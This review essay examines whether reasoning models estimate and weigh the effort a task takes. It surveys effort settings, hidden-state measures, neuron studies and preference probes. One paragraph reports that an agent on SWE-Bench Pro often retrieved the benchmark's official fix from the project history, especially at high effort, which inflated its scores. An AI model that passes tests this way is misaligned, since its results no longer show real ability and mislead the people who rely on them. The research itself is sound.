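Longer answers are usually less accurate. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models, two of them at three effort settings each, on three sets of competition maths problems and the science questions in GPQA. They sampled 25 answers to every question, sorted them into five bins by length, and correlated length with the average accuracy in each bin. The correlation averaged −0.59 and was positive in only 3 of the 32 combinations of model, setting and question set, all from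 GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Stopping too early may be the main risk at that setting, while elsewhere a long answer tends to mean that the model is struggling.

These correlations look stronger than they are. If accuracy rose in even steps from 50% in the first bin to 54% in the last, the correlation would be about 1, even though length would barely help predict whether a given answer was right. And if the bins mix answers to different questions, as the description suggests, most of the long answers and most of the failures will come from hard questions. In that case, the negative correlation would not show that extra length lowers accuracy.

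#### How late a prediction settles

Chen and colleagues propose a different measure, based on how deep in the network the model's prediction of each token settles. They take the hidden state at every layer and apply the step that normally turns the top layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. This gives a provisional prediction q at each layer, which they compare with the final prediction p:

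D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the entropy of a prediction. D is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. A token settles at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less. A deep-thinking token is one that settles in about the last 15% of the network (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). An answer of 1,000 tokens with 150 deep-thinking tokens has a deep-thinking ratio of 0.15.

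In the paper's example, words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while the number after an equals sign settles late. Across the same 32 combinations, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69 and was negative in only two. The best of four measures of the model's confidence averaged 0.61, and preferring short answers would give 0.59, so the ratio's advantage is modest. The tests cover only maths and science, not code or tool use.

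The ratio can also help to choose among answers. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, a vote among 48 answers scored 92.7% on the 2025 AIME. Keeping only the 24 answers with the highest ratio in their first 50 tokens raised the score to 94.7% and halved the computation, since the other 24 could stop after 50 tokens. But those 50 tokens contain hardly any of the work, so their ratio can't measure the effort that the whole answer will take. It may instead reflect how the answer opens, which *Beyond the Opening* found has a lasting influence on the rest.

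The name "deep-thinking" is also a little misleading, because every token passes through all the layers. A token whose prediction settles in a late layer uses no more computation than one whose prediction settles early.

#### The size of the hidden state

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, measure what they call reasoning intensity by the length of the hidden-state vector, known as its ℓ2 norm:

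‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …)

A hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5) has a norm of √5.25, or about 2.3. In the Qwen3 models, the average norm stays fairly low through most of the network and rises steeply in about the last quarter of the layers. The average norm is also higher when the models reason step by step than when they answer directly.

To connect the norm with reasoning, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They selected features that were more active in step-by-step responses than in direct answers to the same questions. The norm and the activity of these features had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 across the layers of four models. In the later layers, the norm also correlated at 0.52 to 0.67 with the entropy of the model's final predictions, which tends to be high at turning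 points in the reasoning.

The link with the features is weaker evidence than it looks. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so its norm tends to grow with depth and will correlate with anything else that grows with depth. The features' activity also depends on the norm, because doubling every entry of a hidden state roughly doubles the feature activity needed to rebuild it.

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which assumes that reasoning adds a component at right angles to everything else in the hidden state. By Pythagoras' theorem,

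‖h‖² = ‖base‖² + ‖reasoning‖²

If the base has length 10 and a perpendicular reasoning component has length 3, the norm of their sum is about 10.4. An unrelated 5% increase in the base would raise the norm by more than the 0.4 that reasoning adds. The norm therefore tracks reasoning only if the base stays very steady, which is unlikely when the task changes.

The researchers also multiplied the hidden states with the largest norms in the last quarter of the layers by 0.1. This reduced Qwen3 14B's accuracy much more than doing the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The result shows that tokens with large norms matter for the answer, but this could be because they carry intermediate results, not because their size represents effort. In Qwen and Llama models, each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size before processing it, so the layer's components never receive its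 original norm.

In Qwen3 8B, the total norm per response was much higher on AIME and GPQA than on MMLU-Pro, but this total grows with the number of tokens, so it may largely reflect response length. Zhang and colleagues say that the norm is not a one-dimensional measure of reasoning, because both the difficulty and the subject of a task affect it. A norm that is high for GSM8K may be low for GPQA, so they look for peaks relative to the rest of the same response instead of using one threshold for all tasks.

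### What an effort setting changes

Many providers let users choose how much a model reasons, often from a list such as low, medium and high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several quite different mechanisms behind the same labels. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to follow a keyword in its instructions. Qwen3's thinking budget works by interrupting the reasoning, which doesn't require the model to represent effort internally. Kimi K3's developers penalised the model during training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, and Inkling's developers trained it with an effort value tied to a penalty per token.

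An effort setting might work as a ceiling or as a multiplier. Suppose a model would normally write 200 tokens on an easy question and 5,000 on a hard one. A ceiling of 1,000 tokens would leave the easy answer unchanged and cut the hard one to 1,000. A multiplier of one half would cut the two answers to 100 and 2,500 tokens.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* argues that the effort setting acts as a ceiling. On simple arithmetic, the two GPT-OSS models wrote about the same number of tokens at low, medium and high effort, and on longer tasks the setting made only a modest difference. Sun and colleagues argue that the setting acts as a multiplier, because the agents they tested spent more effort at higher settings even on tasks they could solve at the lowest. Both may be right about the models and tasks they studied. The setting clearly matters on hard enough problems, since Lugoloobi and colleagues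 found that GPT-OSS-20B did better on AMC problems at higher settings.

#### A setting trained on maths

Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, trained models to follow an effort level written as a percentage. They added a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort" to about 40,000 maths problems, had the model attempt each problem 16 times, and rewarded an attempt only if it was correct and short enough:

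length < r × 2.5 × L

Here r is the effort level, from 0.2 to 1, and L is the average length of the model's correct attempts at a problem. If these average 2,000 tokens, the limit is 1,000 tokens at 20% effort and 5,000 at 100%. If they average 4,000, both limits double. The limit therefore scales with the number of tokens the model currently needs for each problem. At 20% effort the limit is half the model's average, so it keeps falling as the model's answers get shorter.

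On maths problems, the method shortened reasoning by a factor of 1.9 to 3.7 at the same accuracy, in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At full effort, one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models used only about 20% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems.

Control over length also extended to subjects outside the training data. Raising the effort level generally increased length and accuracy on GPQA, MMLU and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On GPQA and MMLU, the trained model used far fewer tokens than the original but was less accurate. On the LSAT, it was more accurate. Control over length therefore transferred more reliably than the ability to use fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

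The model could produce this result without estimating how long each problem will take and multiplying by the chosen percentage. The speed control on a video player shortens every film in the same proportion without using the film's length. A model could learn to skip its final checks at low effort, or to accept the first answer it reaches. Every answer would get shorter, and hard problems would still take longer than easy ones because they have more necessary steps. One of the printed examples looks a lot like this. At 50% effort, the model worked on a question about colouring an octagon, wrote "But I'm not sure", and submitted 73, when the correct answer was 371.

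The steering experiments on reasoning length have the same ambiguity, since they may change a control rather than an estimate of effort. A control acts on something all tasks share, such as when to stop, how often to check or which word to begin with, while an estimate must use information about each new problem to vary correctly with it. Researchers could help separate the two by fitting a length probe on maths and testing it on law questions and bug reports at a fixed effort setting.

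#### Effort levels in agents

Sun and colleagues tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on maths problems, science questions and two sets of agent tasks, one in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench) and one involving changes to real software projects (SWE-Bench Pro). To keep costs comparable, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On Terminal-Bench, raising the effort level from low to extra high multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

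On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, but more reasoning in each step explains only part of this increase. The number of model calls also rose, from 14.7 to 28.4, and input tokens accounted for $0.43 of the $0.97 increase.

Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6-luna made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. The agent reasoned less in each step but took more steps, so a lower effort setting can mean more total work. A probe that perfectly predicted reasoning per step might therefore still rank these runs incorrectly by total work.

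The effort setting also changes what the agents do. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project history can contain the official fix for the bug. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high fell from 77% to 59%. Agents also verified their work more at higher effort levels, including on tasks where they failed at both the lowest and the highest level. A single scale of effort doesn't describe these differences in strategy well.

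Raising the effort setting sometimes appeared to make a model fail tasks it had solved at a lower setting. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight tasks at extra high effort that it had solved at high effort, and solved only five new ones. But each result comes from a single run. In a follow-up with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance, so they are weak evidence that extra effort does harm.

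Sun and colleagues also asked the models to choose an effort level from the task description. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. A model with a useful estimate of the coming work should do better, if it could use that estimate to choose. But as with agents' written forecasts of their token use, poor answers don't rule out an internal estimate.

### Token counts and human response times

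De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with people's response times on seven kinds of reasoning task. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports that the two measures had an average correlation of 0.57 across problems within each task, and a correlation of 0.97 across the seven task averages.

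*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings. It used six tasks: sums written in digits, sums written in words, syllogisms, judgments of whether statements are consistent, problems about relations between things, and judgments about causes. Token counts correlated with human response times within every task at every setting (0.24 to 0.91). Across the six task averages, the correlation was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high.

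Six averages are very few. The usual way to find the uncertainty of a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With r = 0.893 and n = 6, z is 1.44 and its standard error is 0.58, so the 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 2.57. Converted back into correlations, this is roughly 0.30 to 0.99. The true agreement across tasks could be nearly perfect or fairly weak. Two of the six tasks are also sums that differ only in how the numbers are written. If we count them as one task and the correlation stays the same, the lower end falls to about 0.05. De Varda and colleagues' own figure is more secure, since a correlation of 0.97 over seven tasks gives an interval from about 0.80 to just under 1.

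The stability across effort settings is less informative than it seems. The paper finds that the setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere, and notes that agreement can't be expected to change if the length doesn't. The statistical comparison between settings was also inconclusive. A better test would use problems hard enough that high effort produces much longer reasoning.

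#### Objections and replies

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* summarises three published objections to the comparison with people, along with de Varda and colleagues' replies.

Vankov and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting in GPT-OSS-120B and found little change in accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long reasoning for "2 + 2". They suggest that token counts may reflect a learned habit of writing at length rather than effort allocated to the problem. De Varda and colleagues reply that models have a minimum length for trivial questions but write more as problems become more complex.

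*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* supports this reply with arithmetic. The models wrote more tokens on the harder type of sum in 47 of 48 comparisons, such as three numbers against two. Some of this is expected, because a sum with more numbers takes more tokens to write out. Sums that require carrying are a better test. People were reliably slower on these when the numbers were in digits (p = 0.007) but not when they were in words (p = 0.26), and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern in its token counts. A fixed habit of verbosity is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the effect could be about the same size in both formats even though it is significant in only one, so the shared pattern is weak evidence that the model matches people in detail.

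Hu (2026) objects that the written reasoning may help the model produce later text without accurately describing the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues answer that the reasoning doesn't have to be transparent, since people's accounts of their own thinking aren't either. This seems right for a comparison of lengths, because the number of tokens can track the amount of work even if the reasoning misdescribes it.

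Dujmović (2026) compares a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly without working in the same way. De Varda and colleagues accept that their claim concerns what the problems demand of any good solver, not the procedure that people and models use. This largely concedes Dujmović's point, which also applies to whether models have an internal estimate of effort. A simple program that adds numbers column by column takes more steps when there are more digits and carries, so its running time would correlate with people's response times even though it has no estimate of effort.

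#### A task with fewer surface cues

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used a task in which difficulty is harder to recognise from the form of the question. Each of the 160 items gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two explanations better fits what happened in between. The response times of 120 people correlated strongly with item length (r = 0.67), so Arthur removed the effect of length from both response times and token counts.

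The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 in seven reasoning models. All were clearly above zero, but even the highest accounts for only about 30% of the variation. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training for long reasoning, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step, which was not statistically significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. Models may therefore not need reasoning training to show some agreement with people. Such training can matter on other tasks, though. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* cites a study in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's answers correlated with human times at 0.34 on average, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

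Arthur's correlations also depend on how many answers the researcher samples. Averaging 25 randomly sampled answers per item raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. So part of the gap between people and models in a single run comes from random variation in length.

The same items also tended to be difficult for both models and people. People were right on 82.5% of the items that R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of those it got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. Items with two nearly equal explanations would lead to more errors and slower responses in both. The agreement shows that the items place similar demands on people and models, but not that either estimates those demands beforehand.

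### Looking for a multiple-demand network

The human brain has something closer to a shared effort signal. The multiple-demand network is a set of regions, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active as maths problems, logic puzzles, memory tasks and the learning of new tasks get harder. If a language model had comparable units, their activity should rise with difficulty in many kinds of task, and disabling them should affect all of those tasks.

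In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to find units that were more active on hard sums than on easy ones. They gave both kinds of sums to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, and ranked the units by the difference in activity. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and tested the models on maths questions. As controls, they separately disabled the lowest-ranked 1% and 15 random selections of 1% each.

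Disabling the top units did no more damage than disabling random ones. On the MATH problems, disabling the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage than disabling the top or random ones. So the units that respond most to hard sums don't seem to be especially important for doing maths. They may respond to larger numbers, or to some other difference between the two sets of sums.

Jamaa and colleagues also used stories about people's false beliefs to select units, then tested accuracy on questions about what characters believe. Accuracy fell more when they disabled the units selected with sums than when they disabled the units selected with stories. This could suggest that the arithmetic units are useful for difficult tasks in general, but it is poor evidence for a multiple-demand network without a control showing that those units matter more than random ones.

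#### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, had much more success in finding neurons that matter for particular tasks. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning, which they associate with the multiple-demand network, includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. For each task, they wrote pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each neuron by

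score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × effect on the answer

Here a neuron's effect on the answer is how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the neuron's activity (the gradient). In six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores on each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

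They also set these neurons to their activity on the alternative question and measured the effect on other tasks. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
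| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The pattern was similar in all six models and with different cut-offs for selecting neurons. It also held whether the researchers set the neurons to zero or to their average activity. Vocabulary could explain some of the pattern, since social questions mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects and materials. But Han and colleagues found that the overlap still carried information about the domain after they accounted for similarity of meaning. In GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, they found a separation between language and the three kinds of reasoning, but not among the three kinds.

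Maths and code share many important neurons in these models, which makes a shared effort signal for those two more plausible. Social and physical reasoning rely on mostly different neurons, but a single signal could still cover them if different neurons in each domain contributed to the same direction in the hidden states.

The scoring method would miss an effort signal if the model had one. Han and colleagues matched the two questions in each pair for length, format and general complexity. If a neuron has an activity of 3 on both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 because the sums are equally hard, the difference is zero and so is its score, however strongly the neuron affects the answer. The study shows that the neurons needed to reach the right answers are partly specialised, but it doesn't test whether a separate set of neurons responds to difficulty.

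Jamaa and colleagues varied difficulty, but only in addition and subtraction. To combine the two designs, researchers would choose easy and hard questions in all four domains, match them for length and vocabulary, and select neurons that respond to difficulty in three of the domains. The neurons would resemble a multiple-demand network if they also responded to difficulty in the fourth domain and disabling them lowered accuracy there more on hard questions than on easy ones.

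## Whether the model weighs cost against benefit

A model can represent accurately how much work a task will take and still give that work no weight when it decides what to do. In the strict sense, a cost is something that counts against an option when the model chooses. The usual form is

U = B − λC

Here B is the expected benefit of an option, C is the work it requires, and λ is how much each unit of work counts against it. The model tends to choose the option with the higher U.

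Suppose a model can either correct every date in a long document (benefit 5, work 4) or only the dates in the summary (benefit 4, work 1). If λ is 0.5, the two options are worth 3 and 3.5, so the model corrects only the summary. If λ is 0, they are worth 5 and 4, so it corrects the whole document. The model could represent the work exactly in both cases, and a probe for C would then score perfectly even though the model's choices differ.

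The choice alone doesn't reveal λ either. A model that corrects only the summary might be avoiding work, or it might give work no weight and see little benefit in correcting the rest. A researcher can tell these explanations apart only by varying C while holding B fixed, or the reverse.

### Training that penalises length

Some training methods give less reward for longer outputs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with a requested effort level from 1 to 100 and a length penalty that depends on that level. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. On GSM8K, this shortened the answers of Qwen2.5 7B by 22% and those of Llama 3 8B by 13%, with no significant change in accuracy.

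Penalizing output length in training does not necessarily teach a model to weigh cost against benefit, because the model could also shorten its answers by skipping the final checks on every task. Length penalties also do not discourage a model from running a slow test suite or a resource-intensive search.

Behaviour at different effort settings doesn't show whether the model weighs effort against benefit. Sun and colleagues found that agents put in extra effort at higher settings even on tasks they could solve at the lowest one. A high setting might lower λ, so that even a tiny expected benefit justifies more work, or it might trigger extra steps regardless of their expected benefit.

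### Neurons that track expected reward

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that predict reward. By a neuron they mean one entry of the hidden state. They trained a small network to read the hidden state at each token and estimate V, the chance that the model will end with a correct answer. The training compares each estimate with the next one:

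δ = γV(next) − V(current)

If V rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after a good step, δ is about 0.3. Training pushes the squared differences towards zero and ties the last estimate to whether the answer was right. The discount γ is 0.99999 per token, so a correct answer counts as 0.99 after 1,000 tokens and 0.85 after 16,000, the longest answer allowed. V is therefore almost entirely expected success, with a small penalty for length that the researchers set through γ.

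To find the important neurons, they ranked the network's inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The network still predicted success about as well from less than 1% of the neurons, which they call value neurons. Predictions made before the model began its answer were only moderately accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two question sets, compared with 0.62 for question length. They had chosen the best number of neurons for each comparison to get the 0.67 average. In Qwen3.5 0.8B, question length predicted success better on both sets.

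#### Overlap between datasets

They then identified value neurons separately on GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC (school science questions), and measured the overlap between each pair of datasets. Overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If a hidden state has 5,000 entries and each set contains 50 chosen at random, the expected overlap is about 0.005.

In three early layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the overlap was above this baseline for every pair of datasets, and it generally rose sharply as the sets were narrowed to the highest-ranked neurons. Xu and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving figures. They do give figures for a comparison between models, using MATH500 for every set. The overlap between a 7-billion-parameter model and each of two versions trained further with reinforcement learning was 0.28 and 0.29 for the top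 1% of neurons, which means that a little under half of the neurons in each set were shared.

Random selection is a lenient baseline, because any probe could select the same few entries with unusually large values. But neurons selected by a probe for next-token prediction overlapped with the value neurons by only 0.7%, compared with 0.5% for random neurons, which counts against this explanation. The study lacks a ceiling for comparison, such as the overlap between neurons selected by two probes fitted on different answers to the same dataset.

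Even complete overlap would be weaker evidence than transfer of a fitted probe, because overlap shows only which neurons the probes use, while transfer tests whether a probe fitted on one task works on another. Suppose two probes both use neurons 1 and 2, with weights (1, 1) for maths and (1, −1) for code. The overlap is 1, but if the two neurons vary independently and by the same amount, the probes' readings are uncorrelated. If the code weights were (−1, −1) instead, the maths probe would rank programs in reverse order. Two probes could also give the same reading from entirely different neurons.

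Xu and colleagues ran one transfer test. A value probe trained on MATH500 in Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.69 on GSM8K, another set of maths problems, slightly above the 0.66 for question length. They also found value neurons for programming and for following instructions, but they report no overlap or transfer between those tasks and maths.

#### Removing the neurons

Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cut accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons left accuracy at about 75%, and zeroing important neurons picked in several other ways did less damage than zeroing value neurons. The table shows the results of zeroing value neurons in layer 2 that were identified on maths.

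| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward. But a model that lost only its estimate of success should still be able to add, so a fall to 1.2% looks more like damage to the computation itself.

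Factual recall could also have survived because the answers were short. If the damage caused a fatal error at one token in a thousand, a five-token answer would have no such error 99.5% of the time, compared with 61% for a 500-token solution. Testing factual questions that need long answers would help rule this out. Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary and mention neurons with large activations as a possible confound.

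They also identified "dopamine neurons", which track δ, the change in expected success after each paragraph. Using the dopamine probe to choose among four possible continuations at each paragraph raised average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) had already studied signals like δ in Llama 3 70B. A model that weighed effort against benefit would need a similar forecast of how much the next step will help, but it would also have to compare that forecast with the effort that step would take. These experiments don't test whether models make that comparison.

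### A direction for preference

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B two tasks at a time and had each model choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They used the choices to give each task a utility, a number fitted so that the model is more likely to choose the task with the higher utility. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the hidden state at the end of its prompt.

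On new tasks, the predictions correlated with utility at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left out each of 14 topics in turn, including maths and coding, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe fitted to the output of a separate text-reading model did worse, especially on the omitted topics. The researchers pooled predictions across topics before computing these correlations, so part of the score may come from ranking whole topics, such as placing harmful requests below ordinary ones.

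A further test gives better evidence that the first direction captured something general. When researchers deleted it from Gemma's hidden states and fitted a second probe, the new probe predicted utilities almost as well as the first on topics in its training data, but far worse on topics left out. This resembles the earlier finding that models have both general and task-specific directions for truth.

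#### Steering the choice

In Gemma, adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99% over the range of strengths tested. A random direction had no effect. In Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, the same method barely changed the choices, but that pilot used only ten pairs of tasks.

The direction isn't necessary for choosing, even in Gemma. When Gilg and colleagues deleted it, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same. They suggest that the model spreads the computation over many directions.

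#### Other personas

The researchers also prompted Gemma to adopt six other personas. The probe fitted to the default assistant's choices predicted each persona's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did. The hardest case was an evil persona, whose utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's and 0.24 with the probe's predictions, which therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Steering with the assistant's direction changed the choices of all six personas. In Qwen, transfer largely disappeared when the researchers trained a sadistic character into the weights, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05 for the two directions of transfer.

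The "slacker" persona resembles a model with a large λ. Its prompt includes the line "Effort is your enemy" and describes a preference for whichever task takes less thinking. The slacker's probe predicted its own persona's utilities more accurately than any other persona's probe did, but it transferred worst to the other personas at every layer tested. Its direction was also nearly orthogonal to those of the other probes.

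We would expect this if the model can represent how much work a task takes and act on that when told to, but its usual preferences depend mostly on other things. However, this is only weak evidence, because the examples Gilg and colleagues print of the slacker's least preferred tasks are harmful requests, not long ones. Correlating the difference between the slacker's and the assistant's utilities with the number of tokens each task takes would show whether the prompt made the model take effort into account.

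#### What the direction might include

Gilg and colleagues don't report controlling for difficulty, length or expected success, or measuring how these correlate with utility, so the direction could include any of them. True statements also score much higher on it than false ones, so it may overlap with a signal for correctness, and a model might prefer tasks it predicts it will get right.

Some of this would be easy to check. The maths problems come from MATH, so they already have difficulty levels, and repeated attempts at each task would give its expected success. If the probe still predicted utility among tasks of equal length and equal expected success, neither length nor expected success could explain its readings.

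### Do models avoid laborious work?

The closest thing to a test of effort avoidance measures only behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between n and 2n items of the same task and required them to complete their choice. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). In most cases, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the researchers compared tasks with equal numbers of output tokens. This gap grew with general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and a less certain 0.58 among nine that don't.

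This shows that models avoid certain work, but not that they treat work in general as a cost. Suppose a task has n items, each with value v and a length of c tokens, and λ is the weight on each token. Doubling n then adds n(v − λc) to the utility, so the model chooses the shorter version when v is less than λc. Comparing tedious and creative tasks of the same length holds c fixed, so the gap must come from a lower v for tedious items or from some burden that tokens don't measure. Wang and colleagues also say that tedium aversion isn't just aversion to length. In the reasoning models, part of the trend came from choosing longer creative tasks, which is the opposite of avoiding tokens.

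Self-reports mix benefit and ability in a similar way. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Repetitive or exhausting tasks, such as counting to a billion, scored low, and the ratings predicted which tasks the models later chose. Higher ratings went with slightly longer answers (correlations of 0.18 to 0.30), so the models didn't simply rate long answers as unpleasant. They tended to avoid a task described as too hard for their effort to matter and to choose one that promised a $1,000 reward. Both descriptions change the expected benefit without changing the amount of work.

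Models do respond to stated prices. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 chose letters on its preferred theme 55% of the time, but only 28% when that choice cost more coins. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 42% to 36%. This is evidence of a positive λ for coins in a game, where the model can read C from the prompt and doesn't have to estimate any work. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money would justify a user's pain or waiting time, and Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. Because the user bears the pain or the wait, these results provide little evidence about how models weigh their own work.

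### Separating cost from low value

No study has held the benefit fixed while varying the work across several kinds of task. *Social Priors* (2026) includes a useful part of that design. It presents creative and tedious tasks in versions that differ only in who benefits, such as a user who needs the result or nobody. It also lets the model opt out and sets the utility of opting out at zero, which shows whether the model ranks a task below doing nothing.

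The missing experiment would vary the work and keep everything else the same. One maths task could ask for the total of ten invoice lines and another for the total of 200. Two coding tasks could need the same one-line fix, with the cause in the first file in one task and traceable only through a chain of twenty files in the other. Two search tasks could each ask for one name, which takes one search to find in one task and six in the other. The two tasks in each pair would have the same stated benefit and an answer of the same size. The researcher would keep only pairs in which the model almost always succeeds at both tasks, and would measure the tokens it uses. The prompts would also need equal lengths, perhaps by putting the invoice lines in files, so that the model couldn't choose by prompt length.

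With the benefit fixed, a standard model of choice gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = λ(C₂ − C₁)

where P is the chance of choosing the lighter task, C₁ its work and C₂ the work of the heavier one. If the model chooses the lighter task 73% of the time when the other takes 10,000 more tokens, λ is about 1 per 10,000 tokens. If it chooses each task half the time however large the difference, λ is 0, even if a probe can read the difference perfectly.

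In a second set of pairs, the work would stay the same and the benefit would change. Together the two sets would distinguish three kinds of signal.

| Signal | More work, same benefit | Less benefit, same work |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of work with no weight | Reading rises, choices don't change | Reading doesn't change |
| Cost that counts in choice | Reading rises, model chooses the task less | Reading doesn't change |
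| Overall preference, if work counts | Reading falls, model chooses the task less | Reading falls, model chooses the task less |

The researcher would then train a probe for effort on every task except coding and test it on coding. If the probe's direction represents effort across tasks, it should predict which of two equally useful bug fixes the model avoids. Adding the direction to the model's activations on the tokens of one fix should make the model choose that fix less often, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The steering would also have to leave the model's estimates of success and benefit unchanged, because a vector that made a fix look pointless would also make the model choose it less often.
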